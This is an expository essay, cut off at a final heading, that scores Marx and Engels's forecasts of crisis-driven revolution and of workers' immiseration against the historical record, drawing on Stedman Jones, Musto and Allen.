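# Marx and Engels's predictions of capitalism's final crisis: how they turned out

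## The theory behind the forecasts and how to score them

Karl Marx (1818–1883) and Friedrich Engels (1820–1895) were German writers and revolutionaries who argued that capitalism would bring about its own end. Capitalism, as they understood it, is an economy in which a small class (the bourgeoisie) owns the factories, machines and land, and most other people (the proletariat) live by selling their labour for wages. They expected crises to recur, owners to become fewer, and the proletariat to grow larger and better organised until it took over the means of production and ran them in common. Before 1914, socialist parties with millions of voters held these expectations as doctrine, and in the twentieth century communist governments from Berlin to Beijing ruled in Marx's name.

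Marx had a doctorate in ancient philosophy and came to economics through journalism. From 1849 he lived in exile in London, where he did much of his research at the British Museum. Engels worked as a manager in his father's textile factory in Manchester. Both men derived their forecasts from laws of social change that they believed they had found.

### History as a succession of economic systems

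The best-known statement of the theory is a passage of about a page in the preface to Marx's *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). Productive forces are the tools, machines, knowledge and labour that a society uses to produce things. Relations of production are the arrangements of ownership and command under which people work, and in law they appear as property. Productive forces at a given stage, together with the relations that suit them, make up a mode of production. Marx lists four modes in rough order of progress: Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois, meaning capitalist. Law, politics and people's ideas about both rest on this economic base.

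In Marx's theory, existing property relations help productive forces grow for a time but later become "fetters" on them, and an era of social revolution begins. Engels held that feudalism ended this way, when handicraft and manufacture before steam power came up against guild restrictions. Marx expected capitalism to end the same way and thought it would be the last system to set classes against each other.

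Marx added the condition that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces for which it has room. This may well be true of the past, but it makes the theory's forecasts hard to refute. As long as capitalism survives, a defender can reply that it still had room to grow, and Marx offers no way to measure how much room is left. Yet in the same passage he holds that the economic side of such a transformation can be determined with the precision of natural science.

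According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003), Marx never set out his theory of history in much detail, so readers have had to assemble it from scattered texts. The philosopher G.A. Cohen based an influential reconstruction on the 1859 preface, in which the growth of productive forces drives historical change. Critics find his version too mechanical and say it neglects class struggle, which the preface never mentions by name, perhaps because Marx had the police censor in mind. The disagreement affects what the theory forecasts, because workers' organisation mainly determines when change comes if productive forces drive it, but if class struggle does, capitalism may survive when workers fail to organise.

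### Surplus value in one example

Marx's account of capitalism starts from the source of profit. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), he argued that only labour adds new value to a product. A machine worth £1,000 that wears out in 1,000 days passes on only £1 of value a day. He therefore called spending on machines, buildings and materials constant capital (c). He called spending on wages variable capital (v), because workers can produce more value than their wages cost. If a worker produces the value of a day's wages in six hours but works for twelve, the employer can pay the full market price for the labour and still keep the value produced in the other six hours, which is surplus value (s).

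In Marx's own example, a capitalist advances £500. Of this, £410 is constant capital: £312 for raw material, £44 for auxiliary materials and £54 for wear on the machinery. The remaining £90 pays wages. The finished product is worth £590, so surplus value is £90. The rate of exploitation, s/v, is 90/90 or 100%, so the workers spend half the day replacing their wages and half working for the employer. Dividing the £90 of surplus value by the whole £500 gives 18%, roughly what a businessman would call the rate of profit. Marx objected that this calculation makes exploitation look less than a fifth as high as it is.

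Most economists since the late nineteenth century have rejected the premise that labour alone creates value. The forecast of a falling rate of profit depends heavily on that premise, but the forecasts about wages, crises, the size of firms and elections mostly do not, and readers can check them without taking a view on where value comes from.

### From competition to expropriation

In *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880), Engels traced the steps from competition to revolution. Each capitalist produces for a market without knowing how much rivals are making or how much buyers will want, and the cheapest producer wins. In Marx's example, an invention lets a spinner spin in 6 hours the cotton that used to take 36. Each pound of yarn then contains a sixth as much new labour as before, and a mill that still needs 36 hours cannot match the price. Capitalists must therefore improve their machinery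 or be ruined.

In Engels's account, better machines displace workers, and the unemployed form an "industrial reserve army". Employers hire from it in a boom and send workers back to it in a slump, and it holds wages down. Output meanwhile keeps growing, though most consumers are workers on low wages. Markets expand more slowly than production, so unsold goods pile up, credit vanishes and factories close. Engels dated the first general crisis to 1825 and thought crises recurred about every ten years. By 1877 he had counted five and thought a sixth was under way.

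Crises ruin the weaker firms, and capital gathers in fewer hands. Joint-stock companies replace individual owners. Trusts, in which the large producers of an industry agree on output and prices, then replace competing companies. In a later edition Engels pointed to English alkali production, where 48 works had merged in 1890 into one company with a capital of £6 million. In the end the state has to take charge of production. By this stage salaried employees do all the managing, and the owners only collect dividends. The proletariat then seizes political power and makes the means of production public property.

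Marx's own version, in chapter 32 of *Capital*, is much shorter, at a few pages, and puts more weight on the workers. As the "magnates of capital" become fewer, misery and exploitation grow, but so does the revolt of a working class that factory production has trained and organised. Monopoly becomes a "fetter" on production, a word he had also used in 1859, and "the expropriators are expropriated". Capitalism brings this about, he says, with the "inexorability of a law of Nature". He expects the mass of the people to dispossess a few usurpers much more quickly and less violently than a few usurpers had dispossessed the people when capitalism was created.

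The theory is weakest where it connects recurring crises to the end of capitalism. Engels describes industry recovering after each crash, from a trot to a canter to a gallop, and five recoveries in about fifty years look like evidence that the system recovers. He answers that the cycle is a narrowing spiral, because every crisis leaves ownership more concentrated and the proletariat larger. That explains why capitalism might have fewer defenders in each crisis, but not why one crisis must be the last.

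### In what sense the theory was scientific

Engels chose his title to distinguish his socialism from that of earlier socialists, whom he admired but called utopians. One was Robert Owen, who managed a cotton mill and its community of 2,500 people at New Lanark in Scotland. Owen kept the working day there to ten and a half hours when his competitors demanded 13 or 14, and later drew up detailed budgets for communist colonies. Engels wrote that such men saw socialism as a truth of reason and justice that someone could have discovered at any time and that would conquer the world on its merits. He saw it as the necessary outcome of a struggle between two classes that economic history had produced. He thought socialists should study that history and find in existing conditions the means of ending the conflict, rather than design a perfect society. He credited Marx with the two discoveries that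 made socialism a science, the materialist conception of history (the theory of the 1859 preface) and surplus value.

The German word for science, *Wissenschaft*, covers any systematic study, including philology and history, so calling a theory scientific in German implies explanation but not necessarily prediction. But Engels implied prediction too when he compared capitalism to physical processes. He wrote that expecting capitalism to distribute its products differently is like expecting the electrodes of a battery not to decompose water, and that capitalism's spiral must end, like the movement of the planets, in a collision with the centre. In the preface to *Capital*, Marx likened his own procedure to a physicist's, wrote of tendencies "working with iron necessity towards inevitable results", and said he aimed to discover modern society's "economic law of motion".

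The other favourite comparison was with Darwin. Korsch (1932), a German Marxist, traced it from Engels's speech at Marx's graveside back to Marx himself. Darwin is an awkward model for a forecaster, because natural selection explains how species arose but doesn't predict which will come next. But when someone claims that a future event is as certain as the results of electrolysis or astronomy, it is fair to check whether it happened.

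### Who speaks in which text

Stedman Jones (2018), in *Karl Marx's changing picture of the end of capitalism*, argues that "scientific socialism" and the determinist view of history were largely the work of Engels and later followers, and that readers must separate Marx from Marxism. He overstates the gap on the language of necessity, because "iron necessity" is Marx's phrase, in a book whose publication Marx oversaw. But his wider point holds, because "Marx predicted" can refer to very different kinds of text.

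Marx himself published the *Communist Manifesto* (1848, with Engels), the 1859 *Contribution* and the first volume of *Capital*. His drafts and letters show what he was thinking, but he never publicly endorsed them. He and Engels wrote the manuscripts known as *The German Ideology* in 1845–46, failed to get them printed and abandoned them; they were published in 1932. The *Grundrisse*, his economic notebooks of 1857–58, appeared in 1939.

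Volumes two and three of *Capital* (1885 and 1894) are Engels's editions of manuscripts that Marx left unfinished. Untermann, in *Editor's Note to the First American Edition*, blamed ill health for the delay. Stedman Jones thinks Marx held these volumes back because he could not solve the theoretical problems in them, and shows that Engels changed a word in volume three that later predictions of collapse relied on. Engels also wrote his own books, including *Anti-Dühring* (1878), from which he drew the 1880 pamphlet that became the standard introduction to Marxism. The party programmes are even further removed from Marx. The German Social Democratic Party (SPD) adopted its Erfurt programme in 1891, eight years after he died. A failed forecast in that programme counts against the SPD, but it counts against Marx only to the extent that he made the same forecast.

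### Scoring the forecasts

Four questions apply to every forecast:

- What exactly did the author say, and how firmly?
- Did the author give a date or a place?
- Did the outcome occur?
- Did it occur by the mechanism the author gave?

Marx's predictions varied in firmness even within a single year. In January 1867, in a speech quoted by Stedman Jones, he said only that it was "possible" the workers' struggle would be less bloody than earlier revolutions. Later that year he published the phrase about iron necessity. The two remarks are compatible, because the first is about how violent the struggle would be and the second is about its outcome. In *The Continuing Relevance of the Marxist Tradition for Transcending Capitalism*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2018) similarly reads Marx as holding that politics and ideas affected the timing but not the final outcome. Rosa Luxemburg, a revolutionary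 of a later generation, was less sure of the outcome and spoke of a choice between socialism and barbarism.

The scoring includes a question about mechanism because a forecaster can be right by luck. Engels recognised this when he wrote that the state would "have to" take over production, explaining in a note that he meant only cases where an industry had outgrown management by joint-stock companies. If a government nationalises its railways to move troops, the outcome matches his forecast but doesn't support his reasons for it.

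A forecast can be right, partly right, wrong, or too vague to score. It is right if the outcome came about roughly when, where and why its author expected. It is partly right if the outcome came from another cause, or much later, or in only some of the places named. It is wrong if the date passed without the event, or if the trend ran the other way for so long that there is no point in waiting for it to reverse. Undated forecasts are the hardest to score. The expropriation in chapter 32 has neither date nor place, so on its own it is too vague to score. The trends that are supposed to lead up to it can be scored, because there are records of how many people worked for wages, what they earned and how large firms became.

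The verdict also depends on what kind of claim the author was making. Engels's statement that the state will ultimately have to direct production, "with trusts or without", is a plain forecast. Marx made a conditional one in the preface to *Capital*: once the upheaval in England has reached a certain point, it must spread to the Continent, in a more brutal or more humane form according to how far the working class there has developed. If England never reaches that point, the forecast is untested. (The wording needs care here too. The English translators of 1887 wrote of "social disintegration", where Marx, as Stedman Jones points out, had used a standard German term for revolution.)

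The falling rate of profit is a tendency that other forces may offset. In his notebooks of 1857–58, Marx turned it into a forecast by adding that the fall would bring ever larger catastrophes and finally capital's violent overthrow. According to Stedman Jones, in the manuscript for volume three of *Capital* a few years later, Marx paired every cause of decline with counteracting factors and reached no clear result.

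## The forecast that the next trade crisis would bring revolution

Between 1845 and 1857 Marx and Engels repeatedly expected a coming trade crisis to set off a revolution. They usually gave a year, so these forecasts are easier to check than most of their others. Most of the expected crises came, sometimes late, but most of the revolutions did not. How Marx and Engels then treated the theory is harder to determine.

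### One more crisis

Engels was 24 and had spent 21 months in England when he published his first book, *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). On its last pages, he predicted that the next crisis, in 1846 or 1847, would probably bring the repeal of the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain. The crisis would also bring the People's Charter, the Chartist movement's programme of votes for all men, secret ballots and other reforms. He expected the following crisis in 1852 or 1853. By then the English people would have had enough, and a revolution would follow that was bloodier than any before it.

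Engels got the dates by assuming that crises came about every five years, though he allowed that repeal of the Corn Laws might delay the second crisis and foreign competition might hasten it. He was much surer that the outcome would be revolution, and wrote that "Prophecy is nowhere so easy as in England". He was confident partly because he expected revolution whether or not England kept its industrial lead, so the result of that competition could hardly count against his forecast. If American industry beat English industry, which he expected within twenty years, most English workers would lose their jobs for good and have to starve or rebel. If England kept its lead, crises would get worse and the proletariat would grow to include nearly everyone except a few millionaires, until it noticed how easily it could overthrow its rulers.

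The first step of Engels's forecast was fairly accurate. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846 and a severe crisis broke out in 1847, although repeal came before the crisis, after the potato blight. On 10 April 1848 the Chartists held a mass meeting in London to support their petition for the Charter, but the government filled the city with troops and police, the Charter failed, and the movement soon fell apart. No general crisis came in 1852 or 1853, and England had no revolution then or later.

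Engels predicted in 1845 that revolution would come unless the English bourgeoisie stopped to think. He took for granted that it would not, and added that even a general reform of that class would not help. Forty years later he described something very like such a reform. In an 1885 article, which he reprinted in his 1892 preface to *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, he wrote that English manufacturers had accepted legal limits on factory hours, made peace with the trade unions and enacted much of the Charter. He attributed this to self-interest. Manufacturers had learned that they could not dominate the country politically without workers' support, and large firms could afford concessions that ruined small ones. This is a plausible account of why the revolution did not come.

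In the same preface, Engels said he had deliberately kept his old prophecies in the text, including one of an imminent social revolution in England, which he blamed on "youthful ardour". He thought it remarkable that so many of them had proved right. He was thinking mainly of American competition, which he had correctly predicted, though it took longer to arrive than he had said. He also corrected the length of the trade cycle from five years to ten, because the smaller disturbances between the great crises had misled him.

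### 1848 and the rule of 1850

Events on the Continent did more than events in England to persuade Marx and Engels that crises cause revolutions. A revolution in Paris overthrew the French monarchy in February 1848, and risings followed in Vienna, Milan and Berlin. By the end of 1849 the old powers had won almost everywhere. Marx, now in London, reviewed the economic history of the previous ten years to find out what had happened.

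In *Review: May–October 1850*, Marx and Engels traced the crisis of 1847 to the prosperous years from 1843 to 1845, when English industry produced more than its markets could absorb. Speculation hid the surplus for a while by creating temporary buyers. Promoters put forward 1,035 railway company bills in 1845 alone. Then harvests failed. Wheat averaged 102s. 6d. a quarter in May 1847 but had fallen to 49s. 6d. by 18 September, and merchants who had bet on high grain prices went bankrupt. Twenty London trading houses failed that September, with debts of £9–10 million, and banks followed in October. The crisis then moved to the Continent as England began to recover, and it was still spreading there when the revolution broke out in Paris.

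Marx and Engels showed more convincingly that the February revolution had not caused the crisis than that the crisis had caused the revolution. They checked a published list of bankruptcies and found no important English firm that the revolution had ruined. Their case that the crisis caused the revolution rests mostly on the order of events. Crop failures and floods hit France in the same years, and hungry people may revolt whatever the state of the cotton trade. England, where the crash began, had no revolution. Marx and Engels replied that violent outbreaks come first at the edges of the capitalist world, because the centre has more room to adjust.

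Stedman Jones also doubts Marx's reading of the fighting in Paris in June 1848 as a war between proletariat and bourgeoisie. The National Assembly had closed the workshops that employed the city's jobless, and most of the rising's leaders had just lost their places in them. Bankrupt small masters fought beside wage workers, and the rebels wanted the republic to keep its promise of work. These details fit the view that hard times cause revolts, but they are weaker evidence that a class had set out to abolish capitalism, which the forecast also required.

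In the first months of 1850 Marx still expected a new rising soon, but economic research changed his mind. English exports for January to August had grown from £31.6 million in 1848 to £43.9 million in 1850, and French factories were busy again. In a passage that Engels later reprinted as part of Marx's *The Class Struggles in France, 1848 to 1850*, Marx and Engels concluded that a real revolution was out of the question while such prosperity lasted. They wrote that a new revolution would come only after a new crisis, but that the one was "as sure to come as the other".

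This rule combines two claims. The first, that a revolution needs a crisis, was unwelcome among the exiles, some of whom treated Marx and Engels as traitors for making it. Events fit this claim well for several years, as trade stayed good until 1857 and Europe saw no rising on the scale of 1848. The second claim, that a crisis will bring a revolution, gets no support from the first. The crises of 1825 and 1836 had brought no workers' revolution, and the crisis of 1847 had brought one, at best, only on the Continent.

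Marx and Engels also predicted that the crash would come in 1852 if the cycle that had begun in 1848 ran like the previous one. The Bank of England had kept its discount rate at or below 3% for two years, and they reasoned that low returns would push investors towards riskier projects. They expected the next bubble to form in cotton and in the steamship lines and canal schemes that followed the discovery of gold in California. New York would be at the centre and would collapse first. When London announced the Great Exhibition of 1851, a world fair of industry, they called it a festival that the bourgeoisie was holding just as its social order was about to collapse.

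From 1852 Marx and Engels waited five years for the trade crisis that, by their own rule, had to come before any revolution. Much of the reason for the delay was the new markets in California, Australia and the Pacific. They had described these markets in detail in their review, but mainly as likely to feed a speculative bubble. In 1892 Engels counted the same markets among the causes of a twenty-year expansion.

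### "Before the deluge"

Musto (2008), in *Marx's Life at the Time of the Grundrisse*, uses Marx and Engels's letters to show that financial trouble in the autumn of 1856 revived their hopes of revolution. Marx doubted that they would remain spectators for much longer. Engels expected an unprecedented "day of wrath" in 1857, with all Europe's industry in ruins and the bourgeoisie bankrupt.

The crash came on time, and it began in the United States, as Marx and Engels had predicted in 1850. In October 1857 the New York banks stopped exchanging their notes for gold. In November the Bank of England raised its discount rate to 10%, and the British government suspended the legal limit on the Bank's note issue, as it had in 1847. Engels had expected in October that trade would go downhill for three or four years. On 11 December he wrote to Marx from Manchester that overproduction had never been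 so general, that it now extended beyond industry to colonial goods and grain, and that the consequences had to be tremendous. The *New-York Tribune*, which provided most of Marx's earnings, halved his work, yet he told Engels that he had not felt so cosy since 1849.

Marx had neglected economics for most of 1856, but on 8 December 1857 he told Engels that he was working through the nights to get at least the outlines of his theory clear "before the deluge". On 18 December he wrote to Engels that he usually worked until four in the morning. The notebooks were later published as the *Grundrisse*, German for "outlines". The expected crisis may have shaped their content as well as their pace, since in them Marx linked a falling rate of profit to ever larger catastrophes.

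Both men sincerely expected a revolution. In February 1858 Engels, a keen fox-hunter, reported that he had jumped a bank and hedge more than five feet high. He added that they would have something to show the Prussian cavalry when they went back to Germany. In March he was studying the number of French troops and how revolutionaries might win them over.

After going back through his notes on French trade, Marx concluded in a letter to Engels of 25 December 1857 that crises in England, northern Europe and America had never directly caused one in France. France suffered passively, through chronic distress and reduced output. Both men were watching France closely for signs of revolt, and if Marx was right, a crash in New York was less closely linked to a rising in Paris than the rule of 1850 implied.

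The crisis was severe but short. In August 1858 Marx complained that the world had grown "damned optimistic" again, and in October Engels remarked that no such flood had ever drained away so fast. Very little happened politically. When the French government executed Felice Orsini, an Italian who had tried to kill Napoleon III, Engels was encouraged by a workers' protest in Paris, which he estimated at 100,000 men, but the emperor kept his throne. By October Marx was looking for consolation in Russia, where he counted the tsar's summoning of notables to Petersburg as the start of a revolution. Engels complained that English workers were becoming more and more bourgeois.

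In the same month Marx came close to explaining the failure. He wrote to Engels that the real task of bourgeois society was to create a world market, and that the opening of California, Australia, China and Japan seemed to have completed it. He still thought a socialist revolution on the Continent was imminent, but he asked whether the rest of the world would crush it in "this little corner of the earth", since capitalism was still rising over a far greater area. Musto credits Marx with seeing the worldwide spread of capitalism better than his contemporaries, but faults his belief that revolution in Europe was inevitable. If capitalism was still growing across most of the world, it is hard to see why the next European crisis should have been its last. Marx may have sensed this problem when he included the condition about room for growth in his 1859 preface.

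### Depression without a crash

England had another crisis in 1866, again without a revolution. Engels observed in his 1885 article that people had come to regard such crashes as natural events that always put themselves right. The outcome was worse for socialists after the crash of 1873, which seems to have strengthened the German government. Stedman Jones recounts that the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, broke with the Liberals, built a conservative and protectionist state, and in 1878 pushed through a law that effectively banned the Social Democratic Party.

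By the mid-1880s Engels no longer expected a crash, or the boom that used to follow one. In 1885 he decided that the sixth crisis, which he had thought under way in 1877, had never fully arrived, and that England had instead had a chronic glut in every trade since 1876. England had lost its hold on world manufacturing as France, Belgium, Germany, America and Russia built factories of their own. Capitalist production, he argued, had to expand or die, and it was running out of places to expand into, so each year brought England nearer to a point where either the country or capitalism must "go to pieces". He repeated the diagnosis in November 1886 in his preface to the English translation of *Capital*, writing that the ten-year cycle that had run from 1825 to 1867 had ended in permanent depression and that the unemployed would one day lose patience.

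By 1886 Engels had changed the mechanism as well as the date. In the 1850 forecast, revolution depended on a crash, but he now took the absence of a crash as a sign that the end was near. A supporter who accepted both versions could read almost any bad year as confirmation, and only a long stretch of good trade would count against the forecast.

British trade had picked up by the end of the 1880s, and from about 1896 prices and output rose across the industrial countries, with interruptions, until the First World War. Both the recovery and the interruptions count against Engels, since the crises of 1900 and 1907 belonged to a cycle that he had declared finished. He was right that England had lost its industrial monopoly, but wrong to think that English capitalism could not survive without it, since the new industrial countries also bought English goods.

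### Engels's verdict on 1848

Engels returned to the subject in March 1895, five months before his death, in his *Introduction to Karl Marx's The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850*, written for the SPD's reissue of Marx's articles on France. He wrote that "history has proved us wrong, and all who thought like us". He said the Continent in 1848 had been nowhere near ready to do without capitalism, which still had "a great capacity for expansion". Since then, large-scale industry had taken root in France, Austria, Hungary, Poland and Russia, and had made Germany an industrial country of the first rank.

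Engels also conceded that he and Marx had misjudged much about how a revolution would happen. In 1848, influenced by the French revolutions of 1789 and 1830, they had expected the workers' revolution to be another of the same kind, in which a determined minority leads and the majority follows. He now thought that kind of revolution was over. Railways could more than double a city's garrison in 24 hours, and the modern rifle fired four times as far as the gun of 1848, so street fighting of the old kind would nearly always fail. The mass of the people would have to understand what they were fighting for, and that would take years of patient work.

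Engels made his most damaging concession in passing. He wrote that nobody can follow economic change while it is happening, because its causes work unseen for a long time and statistics always lag behind. Anyone writing about current events therefore has to assume that the economy stays as it was at the start of the period. Engels offered this as an excuse for errors in contemporary history. But in a theory where the economy drives politics, the problem is worse for forecasts, since a forecaster must know both the present state of the economy and where it is going.

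Engels kept the theory. He still called the trade crisis of 1847 the "true mother" of the 1848 revolutions, and thought that the only major thing Marx had needed to correct was the expectation of an early revival of revolution. He argued that the growth that had disproved the forecast had also produced a large industrial proletariat all over Europe, which now formed a single socialist army, growing daily in numbers and in certainty of victory. He expected the German part of it to become the decisive power in the country by the end of the century.

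Engels's argument has the same gap as Marx's 1859 preface, because he had no better way than Marx of telling how much further capitalism could grow. It continued to grow after 1895 too.

### A new theory or a new date

| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1845 | Crisis in 1846 or 1847 brings Corn Law repeal and the Charter; crisis in 1852 or 1853 brings revolution in England | Repeal in 1846 and crisis in 1847; much of the Charter by 1885; no crisis in 1852–53 and no revolution |
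| 1850 | No revolution during prosperity; crisis, perhaps in 1852 and first in New York, then revolution | No new 1848 during the boom; crisis in 1857, first in the United States; no revolution |
| 1856–57 | Crisis in 1857, with years of depression and revolution in Europe | Crisis in 1857, over by autumn 1858; no revolution |
| 1885–86 | No more crashes or booms; stagnation until capitalism or the country gives way | Recovery, and a long upswing from about 1896; the cycle continued |

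After the defeats of 1848–49, Marx and Engels changed their theory by adding the rule that revolution must wait for a crisis, which excluded revolution during prosperity. When 1852 passed quietly, they changed only the date of their forecast. It is harder to tell whether they revised the theory or only the date after the crisis of 1857–58 failed to bring revolution.

Stedman Jones argues that Marx drew three successive pictures of the end of capitalism and that events discredited each one. In the first, which dates from the 1840s and did not survive the revolutions of 1848, private property had destroyed an original human sociability, and a great battle between bourgeoisie and proletariat would restore it.

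The second picture, in the *Grundrisse*, resembles the life cycle of an organism. Production for exchange spreads in widening circles, a pattern Marx took from the philosopher Hegel's *Logic*, and breaks up older societies. Once it covers the whole world, it begins to dissolve. On this view, a world crisis should have been a sign of decline, so the quick recovery of 1858 counted against the theory and disappointed Marx's hopes.

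Stedman Jones finds a third picture, of revolution as a long process, in *Capital* and in Marx's work for the International Working Men's Association, a federation of workers' groups founded in 1864. In this picture, workers win a legal limit on the working day, build trade unions and cooperatives, and press for the vote. Political revolution then ratifies changes that society has already made, and it may be peaceful. Marx's hopes for this kind of revolution collapsed around the time of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71.

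If this is right, Marx had largely dropped the rule of 1850 by the mid-1860s, since a process of this kind does not need a crash to start it. But he probably did not break with the rule so cleanly. According to Musto, Marx was still convinced at the end of 1858 that a European revolution was only a matter of time, so he had changed only the date he expected. Chapter 32 of *Capital* still presents the end of capitalism as inevitable. The failed forecasts seem to have changed Marx's ideas about how capitalism would end much more than his confidence that it would.

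Engels never gave up the rule of 1850 that revolution was as certain as the next crisis. In his introduction of 1895 he quoted it as the point at which he and Marx had broken with their illusions "once and for all". By then the crises of 1857, 1866 and 1873 had passed without the predicted revolution. The one rising that did put workers in power, the Paris Commune of 1871, came out of a lost war, with no general trade crisis before it.

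## The forecast that workers would grow poorer

Marx and Engels expected crises to turn workers against capitalism, but they also expected the ordinary growth of capital to make workers' lives worse. Later writers called this second forecast immiseration. As a forecast of falling real wages (wages measured by what they buy), it was wrong, because real wages in the industrial countries have risen many times over since the mid-nineteenth century. But Marx and Engels did not always mean wages, and when they did, they described the decades before they wrote fairly well.

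### From falling wages to insecurity

Marx made the forecast most bluntly in *Wage Labour and Capital*, lectures he gave to workers in Brussels in 1847 and printed in 1849. He argued that dividing up the work lets one person do what five, ten or twenty did before, so more workers compete for each job. It also makes jobs simpler, which lowers wages, because a worker's wage tends towards the cost of keeping and training that worker, and simple jobs need little training. Machines have the same effects on a larger scale, because they let employers replace skilled workers with unskilled ones, men with women, and adults with children. Workers who put in longer hours to make up their pay only add to the competition. Those who lose their jobs may find others, but at lower pay, since industry keeps replacing complicated jobs with simple ones.

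Marx concluded that wages shrink as capital grows. Yet he ended the lectures by saying that fast growth of capital was still the best a wage worker could hope for. In an earlier lecture he had argued that workers can lose ground to capitalists even while their wages rise. He gave the example of a small house's owner, who is content while the neighbours' houses are small but feels poor when a palace goes up next door.

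In the *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848), Marx and Engels repeated the argument about simpler work and wrote that machinery "nearly everywhere reduces wages to the same low level". They added that wages would fluctuate more and livelihoods would be more precarious. They expected trade unions to win now and then, "but only for a time". In the Manifesto's best-known sentence on the subject, the modern labourer, instead of rising with industry, "sinks deeper and deeper" and becomes a pauper. This is a plain forecast of absolute decline, though it has no date.

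In *Capital*, nineteen years later, Marx was more careful. He wrote in chapter 25 that as capital accumulates, the worker's lot, "be his payment high or low, must grow worse", a claim that allows for rising wages. He had in mind poverty, but also monotonous work, subjection to the machine and the employer, and the loss of any use for the worker's intelligence.

In June 1891 the SPD's executive sent Engels a draft of its Erfurt programme. The draft stated that the number and the misery of the proletariat increase continuously. In *A Critique of the Draft Social-Democratic Programme of 1891*, Engels called this incorrect when put so categorically. He wrote that workers' organisation and growing resistance would possibly check the increase of misery to a certain extent, but that the insecurity of their existence was certainly increasing, and he wanted the programme to include this.

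The party added insecurity to the programme but kept the claim about growing misery. In the translation titled *Social Democracy 1891*, the adopted programme predicts that workers and the declining middle classes will face "increasing insecurity of their existence, increase of misery", along with oppression, servitude and degradation. Engels still endorsed it enthusiastically, and most parties of the Second International took it as their model. His brief objection matters because, if unions can hold misery back, the outcome depends partly on their strength and can't be predicted from the growth of capital alone.

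### How the reserve army works

Engels's 1880 pamphlet outlined the industrial reserve army. Chapter 25 of *Capital* gives the full mechanism, starting with how employers spend their money. Competition makes them buy more machines and materials for each worker, so spending on these (constant capital) grows faster than spending on wages (variable capital). Marx thought that wages' share of capital in spinning had fallen from half at the start of the eighteenth century to an eighth by the 1860s.

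Demand for labour depends on the part of capital that pays wages. In Marx's example, half of a £6,000 capital, or £3,000, goes on wages. The capital then triples to £18,000, but only a fifth of it, or £3,600, now goes on wages. Tripling the capital has therefore raised the demand for labour by 20%, a rise that would have needed only 20% more capital under the old technique. Old firms meanwhile shed workers whenever they replace worn-out equipment with something better.

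The people left over form the reserve. Some are factory workers between jobs, including the many boys whom employers dismiss once they are old enough to earn a man's wage. Others are farm labourers who would move to the towns if they could find work there. A third group lives on irregular, badly paid work at home, and the paupers rank below all these groups. Competition from the reserve forces people with jobs to accept longer hours and harder work. Because each of them then does more, employers need fewer workers, and the reserve grows again.

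Marx gave an example from English farming of how the reserve holds wages down. Between 1849 and 1859, war, railways, factories and mines took so many labourers off the land that weekly wages in Wiltshire rose from 7s. to 8s. Farmers complained, then brought in more machinery, and soon there were too many labourers again. Marx used the case against the followers of Thomas Malthus, who blamed low wages on the poor having too many children. He argued that the surplus had returned too quickly to be the result of more births, because a new generation would have taken eighteen years to grow up.

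This is a good account of why wages may lag behind output, but it doesn't establish that they must. Even in Marx's example the wage bill rises by 20%. Had capital grown fivefold instead of threefold, the wage bill would have doubled, and the reserve might have emptied. Everything depends on a race between the growth of capital, the spread of machinery and the number of people looking for work. Marx asserted that machinery would win. He called the result the "absolute general law" of capitalist accumulation and then added that many circumstances modify it, which makes it a tendency in practice. (It also sits awkwardly with his forecast of falling profits, since employers who hold wages down while output rises ought to be making more.)

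### What Marx meant by misery

The texts support at least four readings of the forecast: that real wages would fall, that workers' share of output would fall, that their lives would become less secure, and that their work would become worse. Economists have argued mostly about whether Marx still expected real wages to fall when he wrote *Capital*.

Thomas Sowell argued in *Marx's "Increasing Misery" Doctrine* (1960) that Marx did not predict a fall in what wages could buy. Marx often measured wages, as the economist David Ricardo had, by the labour needed to produce what the worker buys, and a wage can fall in that sense while it buys more. In Marx's illustration of surplus value, a worker works twelve hours a day and his daily goods take six hours to make. If output per hour doubles and the real wage rises by half, the larger basket of goods takes only four and a half hours to make, which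 leaves seven and a half for the employer instead of six. The worker's share of the day's product falls from 50% to 37.5%, even though the wage buys 50% more.

William Baumol, in *Marx and the Iron Law of Wages* (1983), defended Marx on similar lines. The "iron law" was the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle's doctrine that wages always return to bare subsistence. Marx attacked it in 1875, writing that wage labour is a form of slavery that grows more severe as production advances, whether the worker is paid better or worse. Samuel Hollander disagreed in *Marx and Malthusianism* (1984) and found a long-run decline of real wages in Marx's mature economics.

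There is evidence both that Marx forecast falling real wages and that he forecast only a fall in workers' share of income. In 1865, while writing *Capital*, he told the council of the International Working Men's Association that the general tendency of capitalist production was to sink the average standard of wages, which is hard to reconcile with the second view. It seems most likely that Marx forecast falling real wages in the 1840s and had stopped presenting the fall as a law by 1867. He still didn't expect wages to rise by much, and gave no hint that they would multiply.

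The phrase "be his payment high or low" also creates a problem for defenders of Marx. If wage statistics can't refute the forecast, it is unclear how anyone could tell whether the worker's lot had grown worse, and most workers would count a doubling of their pay as part of their lot.

### Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen named the period Marx and Engels were describing after Engels. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker in Britain with the real wage from 1760 to 1913. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and the real wage did not grow. Someone looking back from 1845 would have seen two generations of invention that had raised workers' wages very little.

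Profits did much better. Allen estimates that the gross return on capital was about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century, reached 15% early in the nineteenth, and passed 20% by mid-century. By his estimates, profits rose from about a fifth of national income to more than two-fifths over the same period, while labour's share fell from about 60% to around half.

The pattern then changed, and from 1840 to 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. The return on capital stopped rising. Labour's share returned to its old level by about 1900, though it fell again in the decade before the First World War. Allen dates the change to around the time Engels published *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, so it had already begun when the Manifesto and Marx's printed lectures appeared.

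The rise in real wages may have been difficult to see. On one widely used index, real earnings rose by 27% in the seventy years from 1770 to 1840, by another 17% in the 1840s, and then by only 4% in the 1850s. When Marx declared in 1864 that the misery of the working masses had not diminished since 1848, he was wrong about wages, but perhaps not by much. By 1891 such a claim was harder to excuse, because real wages had grown by 1.6% a year since 1860, faster than output per worker. Engels was right to want the word "misery" qualified.

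### How far wages lagged

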